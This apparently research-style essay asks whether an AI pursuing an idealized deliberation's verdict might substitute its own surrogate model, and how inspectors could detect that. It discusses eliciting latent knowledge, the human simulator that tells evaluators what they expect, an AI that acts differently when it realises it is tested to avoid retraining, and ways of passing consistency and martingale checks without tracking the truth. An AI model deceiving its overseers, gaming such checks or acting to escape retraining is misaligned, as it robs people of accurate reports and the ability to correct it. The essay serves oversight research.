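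Other participants were less sure about the researchers. One pointed out in 2012 that a village fool would fail, and asked how anyone could know that a reasonably intelligent person would not. The reply was that an AI as smart as people could reason about the verdict as well as they can, provided the process works "for the reasons we believe it works". People expect a good verdict because they imagine thoughtful researchers with trustworthy tools. If the researchers' assistant would deceive them, U is whatever they would write after being deceived, and an AI that assumes a reliable assistant will misjudge U. Most people would be glad of that mistake, because an AI that predicted the deception correctly and still had U as its goal would carry out the deceiver's wishes.

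### What they ask, and how they take the answer

Even a perfectly reliable assistant answers only the questions people ask it. If the deliberators ask which project would supply the most households over the next thousand years, it truthfully names the dam. If they ask which project would leave the fewest people with an irreparable loss, it truthfully names the canal. The river AI could predict both answers perfectly and still get the verdict wrong, because the verdict depends on which question the deliberators ask and how much weight they give it. Some questions might never occur to them, like the one about insects in the malaria example.

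The phrase "tells them the answer" also assumes that the deliberators learn something from being told. An assistant far more capable than its users might be able to persuade them of almost anything. In an online discussion, one participant sketched a step-by-step argument that a long deliberation could avoid corrupting people's values. In each step, a person spends an hour with a single page of text, and almost no naturally occurring page would corrupt someone's values in that time. If every step is safe and passes on only safe pages, the whole chain should be safe too. A critic replied that writing a corrupting page would not require a powerful reasoner, since a model of the reader and fairly crude optimization would probably be enough.

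QACI's rounds are similar, with a day in place of the hour and a file in place of the page. The deliberators could carry out the dangerous optimization by accident. If they had their assistant draft a million explanations and kept the one that readers found most convincing, they would be selecting for persuasive power as well as truth. The outer AI would have trouble telling whether the deliberators were persuaded by the truth of an explanation or by its rhetoric, since in its model the assistant explains and the deliberators agree either way.

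How they respond may also depend on trivial circumstances. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. An old objection to it is that a person's mood when they hear an argument could influence which arguments they come to trust. Tools can make the effects of such an accident permanent. Suppose the deliberators train their first assistant on the judgments of whoever is in charge that week, then use each assistant to train the next. A century later, every assistant they consult may still reflect those judgments. To predict the verdict, the outer AI would need to know who was in charge, or have some reason to think it would not matter.

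### The arithmetic of delegation

Suppose the deliberators reach their verdict in 100 steps, and at each step they build or consult a tool and continue from its result. If the outer AI has a 99% chance of predicting each result correctly, and its errors are independent, its chance of predicting all of them correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With a 99.9% chance per step, it is about 90%.

| Chance of predicting each step correctly | All correct after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
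|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A deliberation ten times as long requires an error rate about ten times lower, and the definitions set no limit on length.

These figures are too pessimistic if the deliberators correct mistakes. Suppose the AI fails to foresee that an assistant will give them a faulty proof. If they find the fault ten steps later and repair the proof, they end up where the AI expected, and its wrong prediction does no lasting harm. Let ε be the chance that the AI's model departs from the deliberation at a given step, and let *r* be the chance, at each later step, that correction brings the two back together. The probability that they differ then settles at

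ε / (ε + *r*).

With ε = 0.01 and *r* = 0.1, the AI's model is wrong about 9% of the time after both 100 and 10,000 steps.

But this requires that the deliberators can correct every kind of mistake. Suppose 1 misprediction in 20 concerns something they would never revisit, so that each step carries a 0.05% risk of a permanent departure. The chance of avoiding any permanent departure is 95% over 100 steps, 61% over 1,000 and less than 1% over 10,000. In a very long deliberation, these rare mispredictions determine whether the AI gets the verdict right. Persuasion and early choices are likely to produce them. People who find a false argument completely convincing have little reason to check it again, and an assistant trained to share its builders' blind spot will not point out that blind spot.

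Independence is also a doubtful assumption. The AI uses the same surrogate to predict every step, so its mistakes will often have a common cause. In an extreme case, there is a 99% chance that its general picture of the deliberators' tools is right and all 100 predictions are correct, and a 1% chance that the picture is wrong and all 100 are false. Each prediction is still 99% reliable, but the whole chain is now right 99% of the time instead of 37%, regardless of its length.

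Checking assistants against one another works much less well when they share errors. Suppose the deliberators put a yes-or-no question to five assistants, each of which is right 90% of the time, and follow the majority. The majority is right 99.1% of the time if the assistants err independently, but only 90% of the time if they all err on the same questions. In the second case the assistants always agree, so the deliberators get no warning. In Christiano's design, the whole society may descend from copies of one person, who would tend to overlook the same things in every assistant they built. An outer AI that counted on the deliberators' error correction without allowing for shared errors would be too confident about the verdict.

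### Predicting what a program will do

The closest measurable counterpart to predicting a deliberation that hasn't been held is predicting a program's output without running it. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 400 cases drawn from 371 Python and C++ programs. The models saw the code and the input but could not run anything. For each case, they had to predict the final output of a short run and a longer one, as well as the values of certain variables in the longer run, once partway through a loop and once just after it. The strongest of the seven model settings was GPT-5.6-sol with a high level of reasoning.

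| | Short run, final output | Long run, final output | Long run, inside the loop | Long run, just after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

The longer runs were clearly harder, but accuracy fell far less than it would if errors at each step were independent. In one program, the short input takes 5 passes through a loop and the long input takes 1,002. If a 7% failure rate at 5 passes came from an independent risk in each pass, a model would get through 1,002 passes about once in two million attempts. With other factors held fixed, Chen and colleagues also found no evidence that errors increased with the total amount of information a model had to track over a run. They caution that the longer inputs differed from the short ones in other ways, so the comparison does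 not isolate the effect of length.

Models can do so well because they do not have to follow every step. That program counts certain substrings, and the long input is "01" repeated 501 times. For *n* repetitions, the answer is *n*(*n* + 1), so anyone who spots the pattern can multiply 501 by 502 to get 251,502. *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model that Meta trained on records of running programs, reports a similar advantage on short functions. The model predicted 94% of outputs correctly when it reasoned in ordinary language and 88% when it wrote out the execution line by line, but the reasoning took more than twice as much text.

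Failures tended to cluster in particular programs. One routine from NetworkX, a library for analyzing networks, supplied 30 of the 400 cases. The strongest setting answered 6 of the 120 questions about it correctly, and the other six settings got none right. Someone who knew only a model's average accuracy would have badly overestimated its accuracy on this routine. Programs that branch more often may also be harder to predict. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) found that accuracy generally fell as a program made more decisions during a run, though Gemini 3 Pro was an exception. A deliberation in which each answer determines the next question would have many branches.

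### Predicting the results of research

Predicting research results is a looser test but a more relevant one, since the deliberators would be doing research. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), an early test of this kind, asked models which of two AI research ideas would work better on a set of benchmarks. Researchers can find out by implementing both ideas.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested numerical predictions. Three models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight machine learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds, and then carried them out. Half of the changes were meant to improve the results and half to worsen them. Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the old code and score, and the proposed change. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction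 right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions and the outcomes shared about half of their variation (R² = 0.49). Performance varied widely by task, and for Opus 5.5, R² ranged from 0.94 on recognizing toxic comments to 0.39 on dog breeds.

All five models predicted smaller changes than occurred. When the true change was 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. Bansal and colleagues describe this as underestimation, but a good forecaster with incomplete information would do the same, because a best estimate averages over everything the forecaster doesn't know and is therefore less extreme than the outcomes. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the slope of predictions against outcomes would equal R², and all five models had slopes above that. Opus 5.5's predictions were, if anything, too large, since for a given predicted change, the actual change averaged about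 0.8 times as much. A sound best guess about the deliberators' verdict should likewise be closer to present opinion than the verdict probably is, so an AI that treats its best guess as the verdict will underestimate how far reflection would take people.

Experience of similar experiments seems to help more than further thought. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,653 records of real experiments from nine research settings, which took about 172,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. It measures how closely a language model's ranking of new experiments by expected results matches the true ranking. In five settings, giving the model records from the same setting raised the average rank correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. In one of these, increasing the model's reasoning effort from lowest to highest raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65,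 whereas records raised it to 0.89 even at the lowest effort. Reasoning made more difference in tests by Bansal and colleagues, where it raised R² for Opus 5.5 from 0.35 to 0.49.

No AI will have records of what the deliberators' tools produced, but it could have records of assistants that real people have built. Wang and colleagues found that experience partly transfers. With records only from other settings, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73. But such records can mislead an AI that doesn't understand how the new setting differs. In one case, a simple statistical method predicted that a new variant of a training algorithm would improve a system, because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere. The system already used that kind of algorithm, and the change made it worse. The language model had predicted the result almost exactly without any records. Records of today's assistants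 are a similarly uncertain guide to the assistants people would build with unlimited computing power after centuries of thought.

Some of the remaining error is unavoidable. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, ran 24 experiments nine times each with different random starting points. The scores varied enough between runs to set a lower limit on any forecaster's error. U is not random, since its definition fixes it completely, but if it depends on small accidents in the deliberation, an AI that cannot reproduce them will face much the same limit.

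### When the shortcut is justified

An AI can safely skip a computation if it can prove what the result will be. Suppose the deliberators ask their assistant whether there is a largest prime number. The outer AI has a short proof that there is none, so it can predict what any reliable assistant would tell them, even if theirs would spend a million years on the question. It doesn't matter who trained the assistant or how persuasive it is, because the deliberators could find any mistake by checking the proof. The AI's answer matches theirs here because both follow from the same facts.

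The AI can also be confident without a proof if many different tools would give the same answer. In Leake's dialogue, Ritsuko imagines a simulation of the entire history of the universe, up to the room where the characters are talking. The question is whether Shinji, who is in the room, is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. Running the simulation is infeasible, but almost any history that leads to that room gives the same answer.

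Bansal and colleagues tested a modest form of this by having two models carry out the same ideas independently. For 58 of the 66 ideas, the results differed by no more than a quarter of a standard deviation, and for 25 they were identical. Precise ideas gave the same result whichever model carried them out. Some of the exceptions were open-ended ideas that left important choices to the model, such as which extra data to use. Others arose because one version failed, for example when a model had set its own time limit and stopped the training too early.

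By this standard, a question about what is worth wanting is as open-ended as a question can be. Suppose the deliberators ask whether the town should dam a valley, losing it forever, so that every household has water. Their assistant's answer may depend on whose judgments they trained it on, how they described the valley and which losses they told it to count. Two assistants could agree on every fact, make no mistakes in logic, and still disagree about the dam. The deliberators would have no proof to check, so an early mistake might never be found. An outer AI that fills in its own answer therefore adds whatever judgments it got from its own training.

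If every sufficiently good reasoner discovered the same moral truths, values would not differ from mathematics in this way, because the AI's own best guess would be a fair estimate of what any assistant would say. But to conclude that reasoners converge, as with convergence among people, the AI would need better evidence than agreement among assistants it had imagined using a single surrogate.

One participant in the online debate about such proposals suggested that people try to solve the problems about values early and leave the technical problems to their simulated selves. The participant's reason was that people agree much more with the values of their present selves than with those of possible simulated ones. This would confine the deliberation to the questions on which the shortcut is safest, but it would give up much of the reason for deliberating.

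Most practical decisions involve both kinds of question. The river AI can calculate how long the dam would stand and how many households it would supply, and assume a good assistant would report the same results. To judge the loss of the valley, it would have to consider the different assistants the deliberators might build and the questions they might ask, and score the dam separately for each. If the scores ranged from 0.3 to 0.8, the AI would have a reason to repair the pipes and leave the valley alone for now.

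## Whether anyone could detect the replacement

Inspectors from the river town can watch what the AI builds, question it and measure how much computation it uses, but they cannot look up the deliberators' verdict. To tell whether the AI still pursues the deliberation or now pursues its own model of it, they need something they can observe that would differ between the two cases.

If the AI answered honestly, the inspectors could sometimes detect the replacement by asking. An AI whose goal is the surrogate may know from its reading that the deliberators would hate to lose the valley, and build the dam anyway. Asking would not expose an AI that is simply wrong about the deliberators, because it would sincerely repeat its error.

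### The honest reporter and the human simulator

In their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues explain why it is hard to train an AI to give such answers. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. Part of the AI predicts what a camera will show if the machinery carries out a given plan. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still showed it in place. To predict that false picture, the AI must internally represent the tampering, which people watching the video would not notice.

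The designers therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases simple enough that people can be sure of the answer. An honest reporter, which the 2021 report calls a direct translator, translates what the AI takes to be true into human terms. A human simulator instead predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

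In the training cases people's conclusions are correct, so the two reporters give identical answers and training doesn't favor either. They differ only when a plan fools people, which is when an honest answer matters most. If people mislabel even one training case, the human simulator copies the mistake and gets the better score. In the river town, a human simulator would tell the inspectors what they were already inclined to believe about the dam.

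The Alignment Research Center, whose researchers wrote the report, offered prizes for training methods that would favor the honest reporter. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. It also described a possible counterexample to each of the main approaches.

One approach rewards reporters whose answers change when the AI's internal state changes but the video does not. A human simulator could earn that reward by using the internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the answers the video allows. Another approach searches a reporter for the machinery it would need to predict people, but a reporter could contain that machinery in a scrambled form that the search would miss. These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but they don't show that failure is likely.

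### A theorem about feedback on behavior

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. They count an answer as honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable.

In the theorem's setting, an agent answers a question about some variable Y, and an evaluator compares the answer with its own best guess, E. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The theorem assumes that the evaluator is right in every training situation but would be wrong in at least one other situation. It also assumes that the training strategy does not distinguish among agents that behave optimally in all the training situations, so it might produce any of them.

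The proof compares two goals the agent might have:

- G₁ gives 1 for the most probable true value of Y, and 0 for any other answer.
- G₂ gives 1 for the answer that matches E, and 0 for any other answer.

The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, so the same answers are best under both G₁ and G₂. An agent that skillfully pursues G₂ everywhere therefore also behaves perfectly by the standard of G₁ in training, so an indifferent strategy might produce it. In the situation where the evaluator would be wrong, this agent gives the evaluator's answer despite knowing it is wrong.

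The proof relies mainly on a lemma about any two goals that recommend the same behavior in training and very different behavior elsewhere. The lemma applies directly to the river AI. The deliberators' scores and the surrogate's scores agree on every reversible project. If the designers train only on such projects, and their method does not distinguish between agents that choose well on them, it might produce an agent that pursues the surrogate.

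It is also generous to assume that the feedback is correct. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally simulates the evaluator and is dishonest. This theorem covers almost all settings in which the agent's answer affects only its reward. Random mistakes need not have this effect, but people judging what an idealized deliberation would conclude would probably make predictable ones. For example, evaluators in the year 379 would have marked an AI down every time it predicted that the deliberators would condemn slavery.

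The paper's other assumptions also make the designers' task easier than it would be in practice: the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, every question has one clear meaning, and the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. Friedl and colleagues also set aside cases in which an agent knows more only because it can compute more. The verdict U is such a case, so the theorem about honest answers extends to it only by analogy. The analogy seems sound because the argument requires only two goals that agree throughout training.

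The theorem rules out only a guarantee of success, so a method could still work with high probability. It does not establish how often training would produce a simulator, and a training method whose inductive bias favored honest agents might succeed almost every time. The theorem also does not cover feedback based on the AI's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work.

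### Training for a better evaluator and looking inside

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to make honest generalization more likely by training a language model under evaluators of varying quality and conditioning it on how good each evaluator is. In use, the model is prompted for the behavior that an ideal evaluator would approve. Like an idealized deliberation, the ideal evaluator never appears in training, and the model might learn the wrong pattern. If evaluators who think for a week write longer comments than those who think for an hour, the model might learn to associate an ideal evaluator's approval with length.

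Training data can also include information that an evaluator would not have. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a separate persona of a model to be honest about what the model knows. The paper points out that if a reviewer who saw only the model's output could have produced the training data, the easiest thing to learn would be to imitate that reviewer. It therefore uses an outside model that sees both a biased and an unbiased set of instructions, and sees which set produced each response.

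Engineers in the river town could do something similar with goals. They could train some AIs to maximize the number of households helped and others to follow people's considered judgments, then look for an internal difference that separates the two groups. This would work only if a deliberately trained goal is internally similar to one that arises by accident.

Inspectors who read an AI's internal state would have to distinguish its beliefs from its other representations, and *Two challenges for ELK* discusses how hard this is. They might find that the river AI represents the statement "the deliberators would reject the dam." The AI might believe the statement, or it might be predicting what a protester will say. Even if the AI believes it, the inspectors still have to find out whether the belief influences what the AI builds.

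### Predictions about short deliberations

Inspectors can test whether the AI is able to predict the outcomes of real deliberations longer than any it has studied. If it has studied only deliberations that lasted a day, for example, they can ask it to predict what 200 groups will conclude after ten days, seal the predictions until the groups have finished, and then compare them with the groups' actual conclusions. This test would expose a surrogate that treats first reactions as final, and it might catch the errors that researchers have found in simulated debates.

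A good result is weaker evidence about periods longer than the one tested. Even if the inspectors could run a deliberation for 100 days, a thousand years would be more than 3,600 times as long. Good predictions are also only weak evidence about the AI's goal.

### Simple scenarios and consistent answers

People can also ask the AI to score scenarios simple enough for them to judge, as Kosoy suggested. If it gave a high score to a project that plainly poisoned the town, something would be wrong with its surrogate, its goal or both. But nearly every plausible surrogate gets such cases right, as with torture, including the one that overrates the dam.

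Inspectors can still find errors in harder scenarios by comparing related answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) develops this method for systems whose answers nobody can verify, such as a neural network that evaluates chess positions better than people can. Inspectors look for a relation that must hold between the true answers, whatever they are, and test whether the system's answers satisfy it. For example, if two reports describe the same dam in different words, the deliberators' score should be the same for both. If the AI gives scores of 0.8 and 0.5, at least one is wrong.

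A surrogate can easily be consistent if it is simple, even when it is wrong. The formula that counts households gives the dam the same score however it is described, and it never ranks three projects in a circle. An AI that was actually trying to work out what people would conclude after long reflection might do worse on these checks, because that task is much harder.

### Surrogates built in different ways

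A second surrogate provides another check. One team might train a predictor on records of deliberations, while another simulates individual people. If the two surrogates give the dam scores of 0.8 and 0.3, the town should not trust either score yet.

On yes-or-no questions, two surrogates' average error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree, because exactly one of them is wrong each time. If they disagree on 4% of questions, their average error rate is at least 2%. If both were also wrong on another 30% of questions, the average would be 32%, but the inspectors would still see only the 4% disagreement. Surrogates trained on the same books, or by people with the same outlook, are likely to share many of their errors.

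### Offers of information and correction

None of these checks shows what the AI is trying to achieve. Its willingness to give something up for a better estimate of U is more direct evidence of its goal. As in the malaria example, an expected-value maximizer will accept some delay to learn the verdict, while a best-guess maximizer will accept none.

The inspectors should choose carefully what information to offer, because an AI that pursues its surrogate also has uses for information. Suppose they offer the river AI two studies, one measuring how many households the dam could supply and the other recording how people feel about a flooded valley ten years later. An AI whose goal is to help the most households might want the first but would have no use for the second. An AI that follows the deliberators and is unsure how they would judge a permanent loss should want the second.

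The inspectors could misread the result. An AI that pursues U but is certain that the deliberators don't care about valleys would also turn down the second study. An AI with a replaced goal might buy the study to avoid being retrained if it realized that the inspectors were testing it.

A test of whether the AI accepts correction has similar problems. The inspectors could show it evidence that the deliberators would reject the dam and see whether it stops work. If it carries on, it may have another goal, or good reason to distrust evidence made up for a test. If it stops, it may be following the deliberators or only obeying the inspectors. Obedience would protect the valley while people were there to object, but the AI would not reconsider the dam on its own.

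### Estimates that move in a predictable direction

Another test needs neither U nor a real deliberation. The inspectors record the AI's estimate of the verdict after different amounts of computation and look for a pattern in the changes. The rule for a stronger assistant's estimate applies here too: the AI should not expect its own later estimate to be higher or lower than its present one. Let *p*ₜ be its estimate after *t* rounds of computation. A calibrated estimate satisfies

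E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | what the AI knows at *t*] = *p*ₜ.

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

The property also makes sense for facts that are already fixed. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of taking the square roots of the numbers from 101 to 120 and adding up the sixth digit after each decimal point. Before calculating anything, a sensible person would estimate 20 × 4.5 = 90, because each digit is 4.5 on average. The first digit is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the second is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all 20 digits, the total is 78. The estimate fell by 12, but nobody could have predicted the drop, so the initial estimate was reasonable.

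Suppose the inspectors choose 400 questions for which the river AI, after an hour of computation, estimates about a 0.50 chance that the deliberators would approve. They then let it continue computing.

| Computation per question | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.50 |
| 2 hours | 0.56 |
| 4 hours | 0.62 |

On a single question, a rise from 0.50 to 0.62 would be weak evidence of bias, since the AI might have found a good argument for approval. Over 400 questions, good arguments on both sides should roughly cancel out. If the change at each doubling has a standard deviation of 0.2 from question to question, the average change has a standard error of 0.2/√400 = 0.01. An average rise of 0.06 per doubling is six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. When the AI says 0.50 after an hour, it should already expect to say about 0.62 after four hours. The inspectors have therefore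 found that its estimates are biased without knowing any of the verdicts.

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If all 400 concern dams, one discovery about dams could raise every estimate, and even a well-calibrated AI sometimes makes such a discovery. The questions should therefore come from unrelated subjects. The inspectors must also choose them before seeing the later estimates, or they might pick questions whose estimates happened to rise.

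The average can hide a bias as well. Suppose estimates that start at 0.7 rise to 0.76, while an equal number that start at 0.3 fall to 0.24. The overall average stays at 0.5, but the AI is predictably becoming surer of whatever it first thought. The inspectors can detect this by fitting a line to the changes:

change = β₀ + β₁ × starting estimate.

Both coefficients should be zero. Here β₁ is 0.12/0.4 = 0.3.

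Estimates that only swing back and forth can also fail a calibration test. The test in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compares how far an agent's beliefs move with how much its uncertainty falls. For a calibrated probability, the expected sum of the squared changes equals the expected fall in *p*(1 − *p*), which cannot exceed 0.25. Ten swings between 0.4 and 0.6 produce a sum of 10 × 0.04 = 0.4. An AI whose estimates typically did this would be overreacting to each new argument.

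The test applies to the AI's estimates rather than its accuracy, which should improve with thought. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) tracks the probability that a reasoning model's current answer is correct, and divides each change into an expected part, called drift, and a surprise that averages zero. In that setting, positive drift is a good sign because it means more reasoning should improve the answer, but measuring drift requires problems with known answers.

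### What the test finds in language models

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used β₁ to test six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models forecast events, considered contested opinions from an online forum, and decided whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. Another model read their reasoning and rated how strongly they seemed to believe each conclusion along the way. When the models reasoned alone, β₁ was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions, so they tended to move further toward what they already believed.

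The average bias was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions. The contested opinions are closer to the questions people would put to an idealized deliberation, and they lack known answers. For forecasts, whose outcomes eventually became known, a larger bias was associated with less accurate predictions. He and colleagues did not find that relationship for paper reviews, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy. Current models might do better, since they are much stronger than the six tested.

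*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) suggests a cause: a model settles on a first hypothesis and then tends to generate reasoning that agrees with it, so a larger reasoning budget can make it overconfident. If this happened to the river AI, its estimate of 0.62 might be worse than its 0.50. The test shows that the two estimates are inconsistent, but not which one to believe.

A failed test also does not show whether the AI reasons badly or started with bad assumptions. *Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) shows that many ways of updating that look irrational are indistinguishable from correct Bayesian updating by someone with a wrong model of the world. A river AI that reasoned perfectly from a mistaken picture of the deliberators could produce the same drift.

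### Why a wrong surrogate can pass

An AI that scores the dam at 0.8 after an hour, a day and a year passes the test for predictable changes in its estimate, because the estimate never changes. It passes even though the deliberators' score is 0.3.

An AI that thinks hard and revises often can pass as well. Suppose it works out what its surrogate would say if it ran to the end, and its estimate at each stage is the average of the possible results, given what it has computed so far:

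*p*ₜ = E[Û | what the AI has computed by *t*].

These estimates move up and down unpredictably, as they should, and settle on Û. The formula does not include U. The test compares the AI's estimates only with one another, so it cannot show that they are approaching the right number.

Confidence in one's future beliefs is not implied either. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes a reasoner who gives a statement a probability of 0.5 and is sure that it will later compute the truth and then believe the opposite. Its expected future probability is still 0.5, so it meets the condition while regarding its future self as completely wrong. (A logical inductor's trust in its future beliefs excludes this case.)

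Beliefs can also become stable for bad reasons. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) finds that as language models condition on their own output, their beliefs first drift and then become self-consistent. Inspectors who recorded only the later estimates would miss the drift and might conclude that the AI had reasoned well throughout.

An AI could meet the requirement by a trick. Christiano and colleagues (2024) note that an estimator might recognize when it is being asked what it will believe later and simply return its present estimate, so asking an AI to predict its own revisions is a weaker test than recording the revisions it actually makes. Training an AI to pass would create a similar problem, because the easiest way to avoid predictable revisions is to stop revising.

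The paper also considers a stricter requirement, that an estimator's errors average zero over a set of problems and be uncorrelated with certain simple clues. One case study concerns the permanent, a number calculated by multiplying and adding the entries of a square table. An estimator that met the requirement for three clues sometimes gave a negative permanent for a table of positive numbers, which is impossible. The inspectors could not apply even this requirement to the river AI, because they would need the true verdicts to calculate its errors.

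If the inspectors find a drift, they can learn something about the AI's goal by showing it its record and seeing what it does. An AI that pursues the deliberation has a reason to find the cause and correct its estimates, because the bias could lead it to build the wrong project. An AI that pursues its surrogate has no use for a better estimate of U, though it might still make the correction to satisfy the inspectors. This test wouldn't work on the AI that always scores the dam at 0.8, because its record would show no drift.
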